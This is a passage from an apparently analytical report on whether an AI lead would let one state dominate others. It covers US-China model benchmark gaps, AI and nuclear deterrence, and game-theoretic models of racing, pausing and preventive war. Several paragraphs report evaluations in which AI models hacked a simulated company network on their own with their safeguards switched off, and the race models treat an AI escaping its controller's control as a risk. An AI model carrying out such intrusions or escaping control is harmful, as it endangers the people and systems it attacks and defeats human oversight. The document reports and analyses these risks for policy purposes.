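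Fearon's argument applies less strongly to a state that has replaced most of its organisations with obedient AI. AI that ran the factories as well as designing their products would not hide information from its controller or defend a department's budget. The state would first have to overcome resistance from the people who run those organisations now, and a dictatorship might do that sooner than a democracy.

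Davidson calculates how fast a single company's industry would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world's. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If competitors will match its AI in nine months, its equipment must double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that equipment would take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later thought that a company might do better because its AI would keep improving throughout, but he still considers it unlikely that one would overtake the rest of the world. A large country would need fewer doublings because it would start with far more equipment.

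### The lead in late 2026

The best public measurements put China a few months behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading proprietary models with open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 by then led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

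Raschka's figures don't show the gap widening. At release, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The last figure has since risen to 93 only because 29 days have passed without a better open-weight model. But three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison covers only models that the public can use, so it leaves out any much stronger model that an American or Chinese company might have in its own laboratory.

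Other measurements of open-weight models give longer lags. The research organisation Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking-related tasks. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The tests predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the difference is large, and hacking matters more for the balance of power than most of what general tests measure.

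Developers can also make a model look better by training it on material similar to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. Raschka's figure of 93 days may therefore understate the lag. In the 17-test comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

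Percentages are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news. On Raschka's index, the best Chinese open-weight model was about 8% behind. A gap can also shrink because both models are close to a perfect score. A model that scores 87% seems nearly equal to one that scores 90%, but it makes 30% more mistakes.

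Forecasts about the American lead disagree. In Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*, the China specialist Samm Sacks calls it "narrow and fragile". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

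A country that mainly copies the leader's AI can stay close behind without being able to keep up alone, so it matters how much China depends on distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into those that come from its own chips, researchers and data and those it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips or spying, to work out how far China would catch up if American companies slowed down. This division also helps predict what would happen if America stopped the copying. The gap would barely change if most of China's progress is homegrown, but it could widen quickly if most of it comes from America.

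America's lead in computing power is much larger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of AI computing power at around 11% and assumes a rise to about 15% by 2031. The current figure is lower than Segal's for May 2025, but it measures electricity use instead of performance, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The world's total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If shares stay the same under ordinary exponential growth like this, America adds far more chips than China each year, but its relative advantage doesn't increase.

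### How to recognise a compounding lead

A compounding lead in AI would eventually raise the leader's share of world output, because its economy would grow faster each year and other economies would not keep up. But by the time economic statistics showed this clearly, other countries might have little time left to respond, so they would need earlier signs.

A constant lag in months can hide a growing advantage if AI progress speeds up. Suppose Belmark's AI is always three months behind Ardia's. If AI capabilities double every year, Ardia's system is about 1.2 times as capable as Belmark's. It is twice as capable if they double every three months, and eight times as capable if they double every month.

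Comparing how fast the leader and its followers are improving would be more useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. But the length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. The estimates are too uncertain to extend that far, but they suggest that open-weight models are catching up. If the doubling time began to shorten for closed models but not for open-weight ones, that would be evidence that the lead was compounding.

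The cause of any acceleration also matters. A company might improve its models by training on user feedback, then attract more users because the models are better. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as a way for closed models to pull ahead. AI that speeds up its developers' research could have a stronger effect. To detect that effect, governments would need to know how quickly the leading companies' unreleased models were improving and how much of the improvement the models had produced. Public tests can't show this, so someone would have to inspect the companies or persuade them to disclose it.

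Another sign would be how long followers take to copy an advance compared with how long the leader takes to make the next one. If Belmark needs three months to match each of Ardia's models and Ardia releases a major improvement every six months, copying keeps Belmark close. If Ardia starts releasing one every month and Belmark still needs three months to match each, Belmark will be three generations behind.

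An economic lead would also require the AI leader to build factories, power stations and robots faster than everyone else. The United States does not currently lead in this kind of building. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half of new installations worldwide. If AI turns out to be easy to copy and factories hard to build, China could outgrow other countries even if American companies develop superintelligence first.

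## Would nuclear weapons still protect weaker states?

A country that outgrew all its rivals would still have to worry about their nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that even AGI would probably not let such a country conquer a nuclear-armed state. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it has not overthrown Kim Jong Un or made him give up his nuclear weapons.

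Fearon takes the explanation from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state with a nuclear weapon can destroy a city without first defeating the army that defends it, so Kim could lose every battle and still kill millions of people. North Korea is a slightly imperfect example, because nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It already had an alliance with China and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. Russia may be a clearer case. NATO's members are far richer than Russia and have armed Ukraine against it, but they have not sent their own armies to fight, largely because they fear a nuclear war.

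Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose Ardia would accept at most a 1% risk of losing its cities to take one of Belmark's provinces, and Belmark would accept a 5% risk to keep it. Belmark can outbid Ardia, however good Ardia's drones are. Real leaders don't know each other's limits this precisely, and misjudging them is one way such a crisis could end in nuclear war.

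AGI would change this only if it gave Ardia a first strike that destroyed practically all of Belmark's weapons, or a defence that stopped practically all of them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

Nuclear powers hide or move many of their weapons so that some would survive a surprise attack. Submarines carry missiles deep underwater, trucks carry them along roads, and bombers can stay in the air. Ardia would have to find all of these weapons and hit them at almost the same moment.

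AI could help with the search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes drones that watch missile trucks continuously and underwater sensors in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that advanced AI might detect the tiny temperature changes and wakes that submarines leave behind.

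But to destroy a truck it has found, Ardia also has to send the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the truck leaves. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes. By then, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. An armed drone overhead would be much quicker, but Ardia would need drones above all of Belmark's trucks before the war started, and Belmark would try to shoot them down.

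Submarines are even harder to track. Horowitz points out that tracking them would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries as well as better AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that physics also limits how much usable information travels through churning seawater. A superintelligence might learn more from a faint recording than any human analyst could, but it can't recover sounds that never reached the microphone.

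A first strike also has to work almost perfectly. If Belmark has 100 launchers and Ardia has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, Ardia has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each launcher, this rises to about 90%. Ardia would have no good way of knowing whether the true figure was 99% or 99.9%. As Fearon stresses, nobody can realistically rehearse an attack with thousands of uncertain steps. AI could simulate the attack, but only against the defences that Ardia knew about.

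According to Fearon, Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) goes further and argues that some of the detection problems are intractable for any computer, perhaps even a quantum computer. The difficulty lies in sensor fusion, or combining the readings of many sensors into one picture. Suppose three satellites each detect ten vehicles. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the vehicles seen by the first two satellites, and more than 13 trillion ways to match those seen by all three. Belmark can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

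Results about intractable problems usually concern exact answers in the hardest cases, but an attacker may need only a good guess in an ordinary case. So the theory of computation alone probably can't guarantee that Belmark's forces stay hidden. Geist's point about missing information is harder to rebut. If a decoy looks the same as a real launcher to every sensor Ardia has, Ardia can't tell them apart by using more computing power.

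Belmark has other ways to protect its weapons. Fearon suggests hiding some on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the enemy's own country. The United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies can't follow them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. AI would also help hide weapons. The Modern War Institute essay describes a hypothetical in which large numbers of underwater drones imitate a missile submarine.

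### Attacking the command system

Ardia could start with a cyberattack to try to stop Belmark's leaders from sending the order to fire their nuclear weapons. A cyberattack needs no new factories, so it may be the fastest way for a state with a lead in AI to threaten a nuclear force. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating their command systems more thoroughly from other networks. He also notes that the damage would probably be temporary, so Ardia would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before Belmark restored contact.

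AI's hacking abilities have improved very quickly since Fearon wrote in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

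The test made the attack easier because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. More important for deterrence, the target was an ordinary company network. An attacker would need a spy, a tampered part or someone on the inside to reach a launch system that has no outside connection.

Isolation does not protect a system perfectly, though. The Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz although the plant's control computers were not connected to the internet. The American nuclear command system has more than 250 parts on land, at sea, in the air and in space, according to the Modern War Institute essay. People have to maintain and update all of them, and some must receive radio signals, so attackers may have ways into the system even if it is disconnected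 from the internet.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, and a nuclear command system would presumably be at least that difficult to compromise. Neither evaluation shows that AI can disable a nuclear force, but together they suggest that AI is improving so quickly that governments should not count on having years to fix the weaknesses in their command systems.

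AI companies have also found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

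The later discoveries seem more serious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA (2026), the American code-making and code-breaking agency, has told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to the newer standards.

An enemy that broke military encryption might learn where submarines were going, or forge an order. The companies have kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any nuclear system uses the affected methods. But a state can protect a short launch order without relying on difficult mathematics. Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes. If each code is secret, used only once and the same length as the message, no computer can work out the message, because every message of that length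 fits the intercepted text equally well. An enemy could still steal the tables. It would also be much harder to use this method for everything that radars and satellites send, so a state's warning systems may be more exposed than its launch orders.

The United States learned of these weaknesses because American companies reported them. If Ardia's AI found a flaw in Belmark's codes, Ardia would have good reason to keep it secret.

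### Stopping the missiles

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can defend its territory against long-range missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), they are meant to stop small attacks by countries such as North Korea, not advanced Russian or Chinese missiles. The Trump administration's Golden Dome programme would add interceptors in space, which could hit missiles while they are still rising.

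The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) compares this plan with Brilliant Pebbles, an American proposal from the 1980s that needed far more rocket launches than seemed practical then. Satellites in low orbit move around the Earth, so only a few are near a missile when it takes off. If one interceptor in 50 were close enough, Ardia would need 500 in orbit to have ten shots at missiles that Belmark launched together, and 15,000 to have one shot at each of 300 missiles.

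Cheaper rockets make such numbers more realistic. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss in a Forethought podcast (2026) why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says a layered defence with interceptors in space, on land and at sea is achievable today.

Others doubt that space-based interceptors would be worth the money. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that they would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and think Russia and China could easily find ways around them. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) reports that China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and in a system for attacking from orbit. A rival could also jam the satellites, blind them with lasers or bomb the launch sites. With its launch capacity, America could put many more interceptors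 into space than anyone else, but they might not survive there or hit their targets.

Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices when criminals already smuggle huge quantities of drugs. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia before its raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. A state could also release underwater drones near an enemy's ports. Ardia's AI might catch most of these bombs, but Ardia's leaders would have to be confident it had caught them all.

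Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. Such restraint would not reassure Belmark much, because its survival would depend on decisions made in Ardia.

### Whether countermeasures would come in time

Belmark's countermeasures would help only if it finished them before Ardia could attack. A new class of submarines typically takes more than a decade to design and build. If Ardia's AI designed a better submarine detector and automated factories produced it within a year, Belmark's next submarines would arrive far too late. Ardia could also use its AI against each countermeasure, for example by training detectors to recognise Belmark's decoys.

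The Modern War Institute essay argues that any lead in hiding or finding forces may be brief because each side will adapt to the other. This argument is more convincing if both sides have similar AI. If Belmark's AI is several generations behind Ardia's, Ardia may predict most of what Belmark tries. Horowitz also accepts that hidden forces would be in greater danger if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

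Belmark could take some countermeasures within weeks and without advanced AI, such as sending more submarines to sea, moving its trucks more often or putting out inflatable decoys. Ardia would meanwhile have to fill the oceans with sensors or launch thousands of interceptors, and Belmark would probably notice. Deterrence therefore seems more likely to weaken gradually than to collapse suddenly, unless Ardia can win by hacking alone or its factories become extraordinarily fast.

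Ardia may not need perfection either, because it could combine an imperfect first strike with an imperfect defence. Suppose Belmark has 300 warheads. If Ardia's defence stopped 90% of them, 30 would get through. If Ardia first destroyed 95% on the ground, Belmark could fire only 15, and the same defence would let through 1.5 on average. Ardia would still have only about a 22% chance of avoiding any nuclear explosion, assuming each warhead's fate is independent. The risk of many warheads getting through could be higher than that assumption implies, since a trick that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the others.

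Few leaders would accept those odds to win a trade dispute, but they might if they expected Belmark to build superintelligence next year and conquer their country. Fearon guesses that a planned first strike would remain unlikely, because leaders would rarely see enough to gain from it. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A partial advantage for Ardia could make that fear worse, because Belmark might think it had to use its weapons before it lost them.

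### The danger of undermining deterrence

Goldstein and Salib conclude that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AGI race. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, but if AGI undermines it, everyone is in danger, because nuclear states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate.

A government that feared an attack on its leaders might let more officers launch weapons without the leaders' approval. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. A weak state could even threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that the threat of nuclear winter would deter everyone. Missile defences couldn't prevent this, because the bombs would never be launched.

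Some states have already moved in this direction. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch authority if an attack cut off its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz expects the states least sure of surviving a first strike to be the most tempted by such systems.

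Human judgement has prevented at least one possible catastrophe. In 1983, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. If the system had been fully automatic, nobody would have been there to question the alarm.

The first half of Goldstein and Salib's argument is persuasive for countries that have nuclear weapons. The second half shows that trying to escape deterrence is dangerous, but not that it would fail. They acknowledge that a country with the only working nuclear weapons could dictate terms to the rest of the world. If Ardia disarmed Belmark before Belmark had time to build a dead hand, Ardia might come out of the race both safe and dominant. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid such a race, but it doesn't show that it wouldn't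 matter who won.

Mistaken beliefs could also be dangerous while deterrence still worked. If Belmark wrongly thought Ardia was about to gain a perfect first strike, it might automate its own weapons or attack Ardia's AI programme.

### What nuclear weapons leave exposed

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its other interests. In 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands even though Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina did not. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region without provoking a nuclear attack. A nuclear threat over limited losses is hard to believe, because carrying it out could do the threatening state far more harm than the losses would.

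Goldstein and Salib expect a state with much better AI to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposite sides without fighting each other directly. If China won the AGI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its territory, but it probably couldn't credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

Ardia could also proceed in small steps. Suppose Belmark would risk nuclear war only if a single demand took more than 10% of what it valued. Ardia could make ten demands that each took 8% of what was left, and Belmark would end up losing more than half. Belmark could threaten to fight over the next demand, however small, but the threat would work only if Ardia believed it.

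Belmark would find it even harder to set a nuclear red line if Ardia made no demands. Ardia could win Belmark's export markets or claim most of the useful resources in space. Fearon also expects AI to make it easier to spread distrust and weaken a society's ability to govern itself. If this happened to Belmark, it might not know who was responsible. Belmark could keep its government and territory but lose most of its influence abroad.

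Most countries have less protection than Belmark. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the other 184 members of the United Nations do not. Some of those, including Japan, South Korea and most NATO members, rely on America's promise to defend them. If the United States had the lead, that promise would not protect them from the United States itself. If China had the lead, America's conventional forces might no longer be able to save its allies, and America would have to put its own cities at risk to defend them.

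A country with better military technology can still take territory from one without nuclear weapons. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. AGI might give its owner a much larger military advantage, so more countries would have reason to want nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AGI might also make those weapons easier to build. But a country that started its programme only after a rival pulled ahead would be vulnerable until it had a bomb and a way to deliver it, and the rival would have a strong reason to attack before then.

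## Would rival states restrain themselves, bargain or attack?

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can race to catch up, negotiate, or try to stop the rival by force. Its best choice depends on what the rival will do, so several researchers have used game theory to model the decision. In some of their models, two rivals have selfish reasons to slow down. But many of those reasons come from the fear of losing control of AI, and solving alignment would remove that fear.

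### Racing when AI might escape control

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. The pause is temporary, and one of the two states still reaches superintelligence first.

A state that wins safely receives a payoff of 1. The loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser does as well as the winner if *W* is 0 and gets nothing if *W* is 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a loss of *C*. If *C* is 2, the disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

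A winner keeps control with probability *s*, which is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for a state that raced. Roussel and colleagues base the 0.85 loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also gives a state a boost in speed, *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, even a slight advantage usually decides the race, so the boost matters more.

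If its rival pauses, the leading state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

where *L* is the leader's chance of losing if both states pause.

Suppose Ardia and Belmark are level, so *L* is 0.5, *σ* is 0.2, and the winner takes everything. *B* is then 0.75 and the threshold is about 0.76. If Ardia raced while Belmark paused, Ardia's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 68%. That gain justifies the risk only if the harm from losing control would be less than about three-quarters of the value of winning.

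If *W* is 0.5 instead, the threshold falls to about −0.12. Ardia should then pause even if a runaway AI would do no damage, because Ardia would still lose the benefits of its victory if its AI escaped.

A state may want to pause if its rival pauses but race if its rival races. In the winner-takes-all example, both states have these preferences when *C* is between 0.76 and about 2.2, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Below 0.76 both race, and above 2.2 both pause whatever they expect from each other.

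A state with a large lead may pause while its rival takes the risk of racing. Suppose Ardia would win 80% of the time if both paused, and *C* is 1. Ardia should pause whatever Belmark does, because it will probably win anyway. Belmark should race, because otherwise it will probably lose.

In the model, each state makes only one decision, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make pausing harder. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments have grown more worried about losing control of AI.

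### Racing when AI is obedient

A small change extends Roussel and colleagues' model to solved alignment, which they don't analyse. The change keeps the speed advantage of racing but removes the risk of losing control. Setting *C* to zero would not be enough, because a state that raced would still forfeit its victory 15% of the time.

With that risk gone, a state's expected payoff is 1 − *W* plus *W* times its chance of winning. If Ardia and Belmark are level and *σ* is still 0.2, Ardia's chance of winning is as follows:

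| | Belmark pauses | Belmark races |
|---|---|---|
| Ardia pauses | 50% | 32% |
| Ardia races | 68% | 50% |

Racing adds 18 percentage points to Ardia's chance whatever Belmark does, and Belmark faces the same choice. Both should therefore race if *W* is even slightly above zero.

Pausing together wouldn't help either state. If they are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of winning whether both pause or both race. If one is ahead, its odds are also the same either way, because the boosts from racing cancel out. This is worse for cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has reason to betray the other but both would gain by cooperating. Here the two payoffs always add up to 2 − *W*, so one state can gain only if the other loses.

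The case for restraint must therefore rest on something the model leaves out, perhaps the burden of racing itself. If that burden equals 10% of the value of a winner-takes-all victory, both states will still race, because racing raises a state's chance of winning by 18 percentage points. But each will end up worse off by that 10% than if both had paused, so both would gain from an agreement they could enforce. If the burden were more than 18%, neither would race even without an agreement.

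Leaders may also dislike gambling with their country's independence. Suppose each of two governments values dominating the other at 100, remaining independent at 80, and being dominated at 0. If they are equally likely to win a race, its expected value to each is 50, so both would prefer an agreement that kept them independent. Slowing the race would not be enough, because one of them would still win. They would have to prevent either side from winning or share the gains, which is easier to agree on before anyone knows who would win.

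Ardia might still be tempted to cheat. If Belmark noticed in time, the two would be back in an even race worth 50 to Ardia, and if it didn't, Ardia would win 100. Cheating would be worthwhile only if Ardia had more than a 60% chance of staying hidden. A more ambitious government, which valued its present independence at only 40, would prefer an open race to the agreement.

Other countries would have their own reasons to want restraint. Brazil or Indonesia might lose much of its independence whichever state won. Such losses can make an agreement better for the world without giving Ardia or Belmark a selfish reason to sign it. To give them one, the countries at risk would have to offer the rivals something or threaten to withhold something they needed.

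### Shared dangers that obedience doesn't remove

A race could also harm both rivals without any AI escaping control. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes this possibility in a simpler model. Two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B* (here a payoff, not a boost in speed). A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*.

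A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the shared cost *c*. If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each will keep to the normal pace if it trusts the other to do so.

In this model, *c* includes loss of control of AI, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability that leads to a war between great powers. Solving alignment would therefore reduce *c*, but not necessarily to zero.

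If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating alone gains a country 16 before subtracting *c*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when *c* is 20. If better alignment reduces *c* to 5, both countries have reason to accelerate, although both would be 5 points better off if neither did. Making AI safer can turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would still benefit both countries, but it would need stronger enforcement because each would be tempted to break it.

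*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, racing invites a great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Solving alignment removes only the risk of losing control. Whether the other two risks are enough to deter states from racing depends on how large they are compared with the advantage of winning. A RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that cooperation could become possible once shared risks such as misuse and the spread of AI build up.

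In many prisoner's dilemmas, players can learn to cooperate because they can retaliate in later rounds against anyone who cheats. This is less likely in a race to AGI, since the game may end when somebody wins. Abraham and colleagues model the race as a series of rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. In the example above, a country that accelerates alone still gains 11 after subtracting the shared cost. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if the slower pace gives a country at least 1.2 more per round until AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, the slower pace must give it at least 11 more per round.

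An agreement that relies on future retaliation would weaken as AGI came closer. Countries might keep to it for years while AGI seemed distant, then abandon it in the last few months before it arrived.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

So far, the rivals have chosen only how fast to develop AI, but Belmark could also attack Ardia before Ardia wins. War is wasteful, so it is not obvious why two sensible governments would fight when they could divide what they both want.

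*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states fight rather than bargain. One is that governments keep secrets about their strength and have reason to mislead each other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side about a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about the balance of forces, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

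AI could make this problem worse. Suppose Belmark has secretly found a way into Ardia's military networks. If Belmark tells Ardia, Ardia will fix the weakness, but if Belmark keeps quiet, Ardia may bargain too hard because it thinks it is safe.

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which could cause war even if both sides knew everything about each other. Suppose Ardia and Belmark divide 100 units of benefits every year. Belmark has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but Ardia's AI will reduce that to 20% next year. A war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the winner would take the rest.

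If Belmark fights now, it can expect 60% of 80 units, or 48 a year. If it waits, Ardia can give it at most all 100 units this year. From next year, Ardia could expect 64 a year from fighting, so it would leave Belmark no more than 36. After six years, Belmark would have received at most 280 units from peace, compared with an expected 288 from war, and the gap would keep growing.

Both states would prefer some bargains to war. Ardia could promise Belmark 55 units a year forever and keep 45, which is more than the 32 it could expect from war today. But next year Ardia could demand more, and no court could stop it. Belmark might therefore attack even if Ardia had no plans to attack it. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a future invasion.

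Germany's decision to risk war in 1914 partly fits this account. Its leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too quickly. A Russian promise not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans might have reassured them, but nobody could have enforced it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to take the risks that led to the First World War, but didn't cause the war by itself.

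*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a shift in power must be large and rapid to cause war. If states care enough about the future, the declining state will fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. The fall must be more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and more than 50 points if it would destroy a third.

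Under this formula, no shift in power could justify an all-out nuclear war that would destroy half or more of everything at stake, because a chance of winning can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. But Belmark's leaders might hope to attack without starting such a war. If they see a 10% chance that an attack would destroy 90% of what is at stake, and expect no other losses, their expected loss is 9%. A fall of about ten percentage points in their chance of winning would then be enough to justify an attack.

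A rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals take some as compensation. Ardia might similarly transfer chips to Belmark. Unlike a promise, the transfer would change the balance of power.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking its earlier promises, so they might prefer to attack first. Delaney suggests making AI capabilities more transparent, but admits this could backfire if a country learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared.

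One of his readers put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10% and doubted that governments would consider it a reason for war. The size of the shift in power matters more than which technology causes it. If Belmark's missiles would still protect it, Ardia's superintelligence might reduce Belmark's power only slightly. Governments would probably also be unsure what superintelligence could do, and Patell and Guest think that in that case even imperfect promises of restraint might keep a rival from becoming afraid enough to go to war.

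Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over a research programme that looks harmless. Leaders might think differently if an intelligence explosion had visibly begun. An AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to turn into a war.

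### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. The theory of preventive war suggests that the United States had a reason to attack before it lost that lead. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons, but the United States never tried to do this to the Soviet Union.

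The early American nuclear arsenal was very small. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. The bombs were stored unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

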